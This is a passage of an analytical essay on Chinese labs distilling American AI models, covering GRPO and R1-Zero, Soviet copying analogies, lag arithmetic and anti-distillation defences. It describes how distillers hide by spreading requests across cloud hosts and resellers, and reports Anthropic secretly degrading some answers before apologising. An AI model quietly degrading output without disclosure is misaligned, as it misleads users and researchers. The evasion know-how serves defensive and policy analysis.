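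The objection seems right for companies that keep developing their models after fine-tuning, as the leading Chinese ones do. It applies less to a company that buys answers, fine-tunes a downloaded model and stops there. The engineers get better at training models in general, whereas Tupolev's engineers learned how the B-29 worked.

Some Chinese researchers are worried about lockout, though they don't use the word. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1. The team also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University saying that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".

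### How much does Chinese progress depend on distillation?

Sources disagree about whether that reliance exists. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused firms' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner takes a similar view and doubts that distillation is the primary factor.

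CNAS argues that the firms wouldn't collect so much text unless it was useful, but the text is so cheap that this proves little. Its stronger argument is that Chinese developers may depend on distillation for data that American developers can buy. American developers pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for solutions written by human experts, and other companies for training environments, while China's equivalent industry is underdeveloped.

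Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the blog Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and agrees about the shortage. One team told him it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. But he thinks cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback, because selling data has low barriers to entry and he expects Chinese vendors to appear once there is enough demand. He also argues that independent labs do most of the distilling, because labs inside large technology companies can use their parent company's data. The accusations against Alibaba make this argument less convincing.

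Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued on his blog in June 2026 that Western labs distil too, but from the human experts they pay, and that Chinese labs use models instead because models are far cheaper. China has plenty of experts of its own, so if he is right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese developers' costs but leave them another source of good data. However, Cohen and Levinthal's theory suggests that a company that has never managed human experts on the scale Western labs do would need time to learn how.

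Millidge and Lambert also argue that distilled text is used mostly in supervised fine-tuning and the stage just before it, while the big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning collection at around a million prompts, and says a developer with one still has "A TON of work" to do before reaching the level of Kimi K3. He thinks distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final performance.

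CNAS in effect replies that the stages can't be separated this way. A model that starts reinforcement learning with better skills can solve more of the problems, so it has more successes to learn from.

### Where examples help reinforcement learning

A look at DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows that both sides have a point. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's main runs. In the simplest case a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. The method then computes an advantage $A_i$ for each answer $i$:

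$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for that answer, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong answers have −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

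Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on each attempt. The probability of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. This is 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%, so nearly all the compute is wasted, but 56% when $p$ is 5%. If training on a stronger model's examples raises $p$ from 0.1% to 5%, about 35 times as many questions become useful.

Distilled examples are therefore most valuable for tasks that the student almost never gets right. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. If the student already succeeds sometimes, reinforcement learning can begin without distilled examples. Millidge points out that even when success is rare, a developer can generate a very large number of attempts and train on the few that succeed. With a success rate of 0.1%, this takes a thousand attempts per success on average,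 compared with 20 at 5%. The developer can do without the rival's answers but then needs more compute, which Chinese companies are short of.

A rival's model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which CNAS lists as a method of distillation. Lambert doubts that this helps much, because model graders are unreliable, and he says nobody could afford to use Claude Fable for it. The cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. DeepSeek's best-known reinforcement learning run involved about 5.3 million attempts. Having Fable 5.2 read 10,000 tokens of each would cost about $430,000 at list price, plus the cost of generating its verdicts, although today's runs are probably much larger and the attempts much longer. DeepSeek avoided model graders for reasoning problems because a student learns to exploit a grader's mistakes during a long training run.

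### R1-Zero

That run produced R1-Zero, the best evidence that reinforcement learning can work without distilled examples. DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of V3, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct answers and a required format. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work, though DeepSeek had given it no examples of how to do so.

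R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English with Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of R1-Zero's successful traces and had people and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on these examples, then applied reinforcement learning again. The AIME scores from these stages form a small experiment:

| Starting from pretrained V3 | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
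|---|---|---|
| No examples | 15.6% | 77.9% (R1-Zero) |
| A few thousand examples | 59.0% | 74.0% |

The first row supports Lambert and Millidge, since all of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The second row is more favourable to the American agencies. A few thousand examples produced about 70% of the gain that took R1-Zero 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek wrote those examples with its own model, but a company that could buy similar traces from a rival would not need to train a model like R1-Zero.

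The same row weakens an argument based on volume. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that Anthropic linked only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to Moonshot or MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. He suggests that DeepSeek may have distilled no more than most AI companies do. But 150,000 exchanges is a lot if a few thousand good examples can lift a score from 15.6% to 59.0%. Anthropic's count also leaves out exchanges with the other American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled. The ranking has also changed. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in the month Sokhansanj's article appeared, and it placed above every DeepSeek model on the Artificial Analysis index.

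R1-Zero is limited evidence. The web pages used to pretrain V3 included answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says the pretraining data also contained a significant volume of reasoning traces, which helped the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Nobody knows how much of this text came from rivals' models or how much it mattered. Millidge has the same doubt about a recent Microsoft model also meant to learn reasoning from scratch, because reasoning traces are now all over the internet. The method also needs tasks whose answers a program can check. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek still used examples prepared by people.

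DeepSeek's engineers had clearly learned to do more than copy, since imitating a rival's answers could not have produced GRPO or the pure reinforcement learning of R1-Zero. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) treats both as among the company's main technical contributions. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, the older method did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings and nearly as well after careful tuning.

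### Checking the accusations against the calendar

At least eight of the 12 teacher models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek, including GPT-5 and all four Claude models, came out too late to have shaped the original R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither writes long reasoning traces like R1's. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024, isn't on the list. The agencies say DeepSeek targeted reasoning abilities, but the specific skills they name are mostly ones such as legal work, creative writing and question answering, and don't include mathematics.

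The timeline is shorter for Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained using significant data extracted from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 about five weeks later. The US government abruptly withdrew the Fable model a month before K3's launch, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), so ordinary access may have lasted only about a week.

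Five weeks is much too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so most of K3 must have existed before Moonshot saw anything from Fable 5. But it is long enough for a late round of fine-tuning, which takes days at most, and MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Lambert thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on K3. He and the agencies could both be right if Moonshot collected the data for K3 but got little out of it. The agencies published no evidence of what Moonshot gained. Shen (2026) had already reported in July, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

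But the timing helps Moonshot only against the accusation about Fable 5. The agencies also accuse it of distilling Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which had been on sale for most of a year.

Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert considers this a natural result of fine-tuning on text that Claude wrote, in which the name appears regularly. This is good evidence that the training data included such text, but it doesn't show how much the model improved.

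The broadest public evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reports that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that Chinese companies have built software to automate it. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can pay for an American model's answer to a difficult question once, then reuse it in training.

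The projects Reuters describes are fairly modest. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. As late as February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan were using GPT-4o, by then an old model, to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents. The review is strong evidence that distillation is common in China, but much weaker evidence about how companies like Moonshot reached the frontier.

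### Why nobody knows the share

Part of the difficulty is that distillation may not have a definite share to measure. In DeepSeek's small experiment, examples and reinforcement learning together raised the AIME score by 58.4 points, from 15.6% to 74.0%. Someone who adds the examples first will credit them with 43.4 of those points, or 74% of the gain. Someone who adds reinforcement learning first will credit it with 62.3 points and conclude that the examples took away 3.9. Both are using the same four scores. (The two reinforcement learning runs also differed a little. In the second, DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowers performance.)

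Chinese developers also distil from each other, so a company that has never sent Claude a prompt may still benefit from Claude's answers. Outsiders can't tell from a model's strengths whether it was distilled, either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of practical programming, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could cause that pattern, but so could a decision to focus limited compute on skills that customers will pay for.

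A developer could avoid most of these problems with the paired experiment mentioned earlier, which trains the same base model with and without a rival's answers. Both runs should get the same compute and reinforcement learning, and the run without the rival's answers should get the best available substitute, such as solutions by paid experts or the model's own successful attempts. Without a substitute, the experiment would measure the value of having any examples at all. The developer should compare the models after reinforcement learning, because an early lead may disappear, as it did in DeepSeek's table. The developer could then train the weaker model until it caught up, and measure how much compute the rival's answers had saved by how much extra the weaker model needed.

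Outsiders can run this experiment with small open models. CNAS supports such experiments but warns that the results may not carry over to frontier training, where a single problem may take millions of tokens to solve. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to investigate how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities in particular. The Chinese developers already have the models and data to run the experiment at full scale, but that would be very expensive, and a company accused of distillation has little reason to publish the results.

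## Can a copier catch a frontier that moves every few months?

Making a copy takes time, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. That mattered less for the Tu-4, because Stalin wanted a copy of one particular aircraft. A later Soviet project was more like distillation, because it aimed to copy a line of computers that IBM kept replacing.

### The Soviet copies of IBM's computers

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Most Soviet models couldn't run each other's programs, so users had to write much of their own software. In 1966 the Soviet economic plan called for a compatible family, named Ryad ("row"), with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second.

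In January 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended that Ryad use IBM's architecture, the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. Soviet engineers would design their own circuits, which would run IBM's programs. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls the result effectively a reverse engineering of the System/360. But the engineers worked largely from documents. The CIA judged in 1980 that IBM's technical documents, some public and some proprietary, had helped them more than studying IBM's machines.

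The main attraction was software. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, who later became chief designer, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that Dorodnitsyn put the Soviet stock of software in 1969 at about the American level of 1960. Planners also hoped to save time and money by using a proven design, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973).

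According to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), only the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov opposed the recommendation. That October, he and Bashir Rameev, the designer of the Ural computers, warned the responsible ministry that copying the System/360 meant building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s. They wanted a Soviet design that still drew on foreign ideas.

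The dispute resumed in 1969, when the British company ICL offered documents and training for a similar family, System 4. Malinovsky prints Rameev's notes of the decisive meeting that December. M. K. Sulim, a deputy minister who favoured ICL, said that mastering IBM's operating system, the program that manages a computer's resources, would take 2,200 person-years. That is about three years' work for the 700 people he mentioned. The other side answered that switching to ICL would delay the project by a year or more, because Soviet and East German engineers had already done so much work on IBM's design. The minister chose IBM, and both Sulim and Rameev left the project.

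Moscow had planned to start series production in 1970, but the first model, the ES-1020, did not pass its tests until 1971. Engineers completed three larger models in 1972 and 1973. The CIA wrote in August 1973 that the programme was at least three years behind schedule, and blamed poor components, outdated production methods and weak coordination. Moscow had apparently counted on making 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, while the agency expected a few hundred.

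In 1985 the CIA found that the first generation of Ryad computers had reached users seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated. The second generation, which followed IBM's System/370, was just as late, despite a decade of practice. The agency added about four more years to the lag to account for differences in quantity, quality and value for money. Western experts whom the CIA cited in 1980 thought that duplicating IBM's operating systems had taken about as long as IBM took to write them.

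Ordinary Soviet users had computers that were much further behind IBM's than the best Soviet machines were. Malinovsky cites a 1991 study by Rameev, in which the most powerful Soviet model, from 1984, was comparable in speed to an IBM machine from 1980. But the most common model, which made up a quarter of the country's 13,613 general-purpose computers at the start of 1989, was comparable to an IBM machine from 1965.

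The target also became a different kind of computer. V. K. Levin, who led Ryad's pilot project, concedes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Ryad computers could not serve many people at video terminals until 1985–87, when personal computers were already taking over.

Participants and historians disagree about whether copying ruined Soviet computer design. Malinovsky thinks it did. He writes that Rameev had outlined a compatible family a year and a half before a similar publication about IBM's, and he calls the choice of IBM the first step in giving up a leading position. Levin replies in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write software of that kind, and that ICL's design was too similar to IBM's for the choice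 to matter much. Przhijalkovskiy adds that the Urals were only partly compatible with each other and that the fastest ran at 100,000 operations a second, a tenth of what the plan required.

Malinovsky draws heavily on Rameev, who lost the argument, while Levin and Przhijalkovskiy built the machines. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) relies on declassified archives instead, and it partly supports both sides. It finds that by 1967 Soviet leaders had accepted that their earlier measures had failed and that the gap was still growing, but that they ignored other options leading scientists had proposed.

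So the lag came before the copying. The Soviet Union also trailed in areas where it wasn't copying IBM. In 1985 the CIA expected the first Soviet supercomputer no earlier than that year, nine years after the first American commercial one. It attributed the general lag to factors including central planning, secrecy and production quotas. Copying may still have made the lag harder to escape. Once Soviet users depended on IBM's programs, each new Soviet machine had to follow IBM's latest design.

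### How long a distilled copy takes

A distiller faces the same problem on a scale of months. Its lag $L$ is the sum of four periods, and the gap in ability $G$ is the lag times the leader's rate of progress $r$:

$$L = w + c + t + f, \qquad G = rL$$

Here $w$ is the wait before the copier can use the teacher, $c$ is the time spent collecting answers, $t$ is the training time, and $f$ is the time for finishing, which includes testing the model and preparing its release.

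Suppose the copier can use the teacher immediately, and takes one month to collect answers, three to train and one to finish, for a total lag of five months. Epoch AI measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. At 14 points a year, a five-month lag is a gap of 5.8 points.

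| Scenario | Lag | Leader's pace, points a year | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5 months | 14 | 5.8 |
| Slower progress, as with non-reasoning models | 5 months | 6 | 2.5 |
| Progress twice as fast | 5 months | 28 | 11.7 |
| Leader withholds its best model for two months | 7 months | 14 | 8.2 |
| Faster progress and withholding together | 7 months | 28 | 16.3 |

When the leader improves twice as fast, the gap doubles, even though the copier works as quickly as before. To keep the gap at 5.8 points, the copier would have to finish the whole process in two and a half months, but training alone takes three.

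Copying alone can let a copier catch up with the leader but not overtake it. If $F(t)$ is the leader's ability in month $t$ and $L$ is the copier's lag, here five months, then a perfect copy released in month $t$ has ability $F(t-L)$. This is lower than $F(t)$ as long as the leader keeps improving. If the leader stops improving, the copier catches up after five months and then stops improving too, because it has nothing new to copy.

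According to Anthropic, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is the best public evidence about the wait, and it shows that $w$ can be about a day for a model on general sale. Nearly all of the lag is then the copier's own working time.

The stages can also overlap. A company can pretrain its own model while it collects answers for later fine-tuning, and can keep switching to newer teachers until fine-tuning begins. Collecting took six weeks in the campaign linked to Alibaba. If it takes that long again, followed by a few days of fine-tuning and a month for finishing, the company's model might gain a skill that fine-tuning can transfer after two and a half months, when the leader is 2.9 points ahead. Abilities that depend on a larger or better-informed base model require another pretraining run.

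### How far behind are the followers?

Several groups have measured the gap in months, usually by checking how much earlier a leading model reached the same level. Epoch AI has compared Chinese models with American ones on its index, and in 2026 it also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose makers keep the weights private. These comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, made a similar comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using scores from Artificial Analysis. The Decoder reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

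Two further measurements cover only cybersecurity. They come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Source | Who trails | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models, behind American ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models, behind closed ones | 4 months on average |
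| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, behind the best closed models on general sale | About 3 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, behind American models | 8 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, behind closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, 16 October 2026 | Open-weight models, behind closed ones | 6 to 7 months |

These lags are about the size that the simple model predicts. It's less clear whether they are growing. AISI's estimate has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025. CAISI reported a widening gap, but The Decoder notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant one, and suspects CAISI of having a political agenda.

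The choice of tests explains some of the differences. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public ones. A developer can train towards a public test, either on purpose or because the questions ended up in its training data, and the resulting scores overstate how well the model does on new problems.

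The date of the comparison matters just as much, because a follower catches up in jumps and then falls back until its next release. In Epoch AI's table, four Chinese models released between July and December 2025 all scored about 145, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154, so the gap grew from about two points to nearly nine. Each score could be off by three points or more. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, took 9.8 months to match a closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, the longest lag on record for that index. Yet *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to the following month, when DeepSeek released R1.

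Some reports measure the gap in scores rather than months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost completely closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7%. A gap this small can still mean a lag of several months, because even a small difference may take a long time to make up when the best models all score close to the maximum.

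Even on one index, the lag in months doesn't match the gap in points. Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points along with the four-month lag, but at 14 points a year the leaders would gain only 4.7 points in four months. Perhaps progress sped up in 2026. Another likely reason is that the first closed model to pass a given level often passes it by several points, so a follower can reach that level only a few months later and still be well behind the leader.

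These measurements don't show why the followers are behind, or why they aren't further behind. A distiller should trail by roughly five to seven months, but a company that never distilled could trail by as much because it had less compute, or because it started on each new idea only after a rival had shown it worked. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with only limited public information about how it worked. Chinese models also trail American ones by seven months on average.

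A sudden loss of access would be better evidence. If American companies shut distillers out, and the lag then grew by several months while the distillers' compute stayed the same, distillation would probably explain why the lag had been shorter before.

### How a student can pass its teacher

The model so far assumes that the copier adds nothing of its own. If it also loses some ability in copying, $d$, and gains some through its own work, $a$, the gap becomes

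$$G = rL + d - a$$

The copier is ahead when $a$ is larger than $rL + d$. In the basic case, it would need at least 5.8 points' worth of improvements that the leader doesn't have.

The easiest way to improve on the teacher is to discard its mistakes. Suppose the teacher solves any given problem in a set 30% of the time, and the copier collects eight attempts at each problem and keeps the correct ones. At least one of the eight will be correct with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. The student then trains on correct solutions to about 94% of the problems, while the teacher gets only 30% right on a single attempt. The student won't score 94% on new problems, and real collections include some problems the teacher never solves, but the student can still score higher than the teacher's average.

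Reinforcement learning can take the student further, because a test can confirm that a program runs correctly even if no teacher has found that solution. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human experts at the board game Go, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat one of the world's strongest players.

A student can also learn from several teachers. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, so the benefit is smaller. Picking the best teacher for each skill may be more useful, for example one for programming and another for writing.

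Kimi K3 has probably passed at least one of its alleged teachers, Claude Opus 4.1. When Moonshot announced K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks it had chosen, and scaling01 counts 30 on which K3 beat Opus 4.8, a later version. K3 beat the newer Claude Fable 5, another alleged teacher, on only 12.

A copier can surpass its teacher and still trail the frontier, as the Ryad project showed. The CIA considered the project's East German ES-1040 somewhat faster than its nearest IBM equivalent, the 360/50. But IBM had introduced the 360/50 in 1965, and the ES-1040 wasn't ready until 1973.

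To pass the frontier, a follower needs inventions that the leaders lack. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute may push companies to try risky ideas that save a lot of it, and cites DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, as one success. But leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models, so a published invention gives its inventor only a temporary advantage. Testing ideas also takes compute, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important ones, including reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that companies with less compute will innovate faster than those with more.

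### What could widen the gap

A leading developer can delay copiers by restricting access to its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. On 9 June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. A delay of about two months raises a distiller's lag from five months to seven in the simple model.

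Copiers had to wait longer for some skills. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. A distiller whose questions triggered the safeguards would have collected the weaker model's answers. Such restrictions could help explain why open-weight models seem further behind in cybersecurity than in general. But restricting a model reduces its maker's sales, which limits how long most companies will want to do it.

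Withheld models also make the published gaps less reliable. Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones on general sale, so his three-month gap doesn't include any lead American companies have built up in private.

Leaders can meanwhile use their unreleased models to help with research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this help was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If this help made the leader a fifth faster, the gap in the basic case would grow from 5.8 to 7 points, although the lag would still be five months. The leader's discoveries would eventually help the copier too, by improving the answers it collected, but by then the leader would have made more discoveries.

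User feedback may give closed companies another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. A distiller that buys a model's answers doesn't get records of how millions of other customers reacted to theirs. It needs many users of its own to collect such records. Alibaba may have enough, but a small laboratory that only publishes weights probably doesn't.

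### What if American companies slowed down?

By December 2026 American AI companies were publicly discussing limits on their own progress. One argument in that debate was that policymakers should care less about the current gap than about how it would change if American companies slowed down. The lag model shows why that change depends on how much the followers rely on copying.

Suppose two followers are each five months and 5.8 points behind the leader. One improves only by copying the leader, while the other does all its own research and improves by 14 points a year whatever the leader does. Now suppose the leader pauses for a year.

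| Time since the leader paused | Follower that only copies | Follower that does its own research |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.8 points behind | 5.8 points behind |
| After 5 months | Level | Level |
| After 12 months | Level | 8.2 points ahead |

For the first five months, the two followers' scores are indistinguishable. After that, the copier has no new models left to copy, and the other follower takes the lead.

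If the leader only halved its pace, to 7 points a year, the copier's gap would shrink to 2.9 points and stay there. The independent follower would catch up after ten months and then pull ahead.

Real companies fall somewhere between these extremes. An independent follower might slow down once it had no leader to show which ideas were worth trying, and it would still need enough compute. A follower that had only copied might start doing more of its own research. It could also go on learning from a leader that paused releases but kept publishing its methods.

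The effect of an American pause would therefore depend on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. If distillation is the core of their strategy, as the NSA, CISA and FBI say, the Chinese companies would catch up during a pause but struggle to go further. If they owe most of their progress to their own reinforcement learning and engineering, as Lambert and Millidge argue, a long pause could cause American companies to lose their lead.

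## Can the maker stop the copying?

Once the B-29s were on Soviet airfields, Boeing could do nothing to protect its design. It couldn't recall the aircraft, see which parts Tupolev's teams were measuring, or disable anything. A company that sells a product has similarly little control over it after the sale. Until an antitrust settlement in 1956, IBM kept more control by only leasing its business machines, but even the leased machines were in customers' buildings.

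A model behind an API stays on servers that its maker runs or rents. The maker can record each request, refuse it, pass it to a weaker model or close the account, and it can change its rules overnight. It also has many chances to notice the copying, because a distiller needs thousands of answers and usually far more, whereas Tupolev needed to dismantle only one B-29. But the maker can't take back an answer once a customer has saved it.

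### Who can see the copying

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four kinds: what customers ask for, who they are, where their requests come from, and how they behave over time. A developer that sells access directly can see all four. But customers can also use Claude through Amazon, or OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and those requests go to the cloud company. Amazon promises its customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. Honest businesses value that promise, but it can leave the developer able to see almost none of these signs. If a distiller divides its requests between three hosts, each host sees only some of them.

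Resellers cause a different problem because they send many customers' requests through their own accounts, which hides the customers from the developer. Some are ordinary American businesses that offer many companies' models through one connection. Others sell access in places where the developer doesn't, and hiding customers is part of their business. The developer can still read the prompts, but distillation requests arrive mixed with other customers' translation requests and programming questions.

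Even a maker that can see the prompts clearly may not be able to tell whether someone is distilling its model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, acknowledged in a February 2026 brief on distillation that every method described there also has harmless uses. A maths teacher may want worked solutions to hundreds of problems, and a company may want a strong model to grade its own chatbot's answers. A distiller might send nearly the same requests.

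The American developer can no longer see any of the copying once someone publishes a student model's weights. Anyone can then run the student and train another model on its answers without sending a request to the original teacher. American companies do this too. According to Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thinking Machines relied on Chinese models to start reinforcement learning on its own open-weight model.

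### What the defences cost honest users

The simplest defence is to check customers before serving them. A company might ask for business records or limit new accounts until they have built up a history. These checks cost a large distiller some money, but they also delay honest customers and are hardest on students and small firms with few documents to show.

Automatic detection causes less delay but makes mistakes. Suppose distillers send a share $q$ of all requests, and a detector flags a share $h$ of theirs and a share $f$ of everyone else's. The share of flagged requests that come from honest users is

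$$H = \frac{(1-q)\,f}{(1-q)\,f + q\,h}$$

Suppose the detector catches 90% of distillers' requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. If one request in a hundred comes from a distiller, 10% of the flagged requests are legitimate. If one in a thousand does, 53% of the flagged requests are legitimate. A very accurate detector can therefore be wrong about half the requests it flags, because legitimate requests are so much more common.

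Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its newest detector. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

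These are large reductions, but a determined distiller might still have enough data. A 90% reduction in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would have left 1.6 million, about twice as many as the samples DeepSeek used for its R1 students. A 99% reduction would have left 160,000, about a fifth of DeepSeek's total. The estimate presumably leaves out any campaign that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Distillers can also move to a less protected company, which is why Anthropic urged others to adopt similar defences.

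Much of the effort goes into protecting reasoning traces. 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic announces progress against distillation"), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports one of Anthropic's own tests. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% when trained on summarised traces. Summarising therefore makes distillation noticeably less effective, although a student can still learn a lot from the summaries. Summaries also deprive honest users of details they could use to check an answer.

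Anthropic's API sends the full reasoning to customers only in encrypted form. A customer's program returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on the newest models, the API rejects a request if the program has changed the earlier part of the conversation. Many honest programs make such changes for reasons such as shortening a long conversation or adding a new tool. Their developers have to either rewrite the programs or let the API drop the reasoning, and dropping it can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude uses.

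Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block, so an honest customer may occasionally pay for a refusal. Anthropic also gives up revenue, as 许 reports that it turned away distillers who would have bought trillions of tokens. Each trillion would have brought in $15 million at Opus 4.5's list prices, assuming equal amounts of input and output.

A company can also change its answers to suspicious requests without telling the customer, which makes the change harder for distillers and everyone else to notice. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told users whenever it passed a suspected distillation request to a weaker model, but it secretly made Fable's answers to some requests about developing frontier models less effective. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that these secret changes would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

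Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their experiments, since they might unknowingly measure the safeguard instead of the model. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. WinBuzzer describes the hidden safeguards as a defence against distillation, but Anthropic distinguishes them from its open treatment of distillation requests. Willison quotes Anthropic's description, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also discusses it.

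### Answers that are harder to learn from

Researchers have also tried to write answers that are useful to a reader but not to a student model. *The Distillation Game* tests two methods. The first, antidistillation sampling, estimates which words would help a stand-in student most and makes the teacher less likely to use them. This takes a lot of computation.

The second, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, is called Product-of-Experts. It mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker stand-in model:

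$$q_i \propto p_i^{\,1-\gamma}\, s_i^{\,\gamma}$$

Here $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the stand-in give to token $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability the service uses. The sign $\propto$ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the defence.

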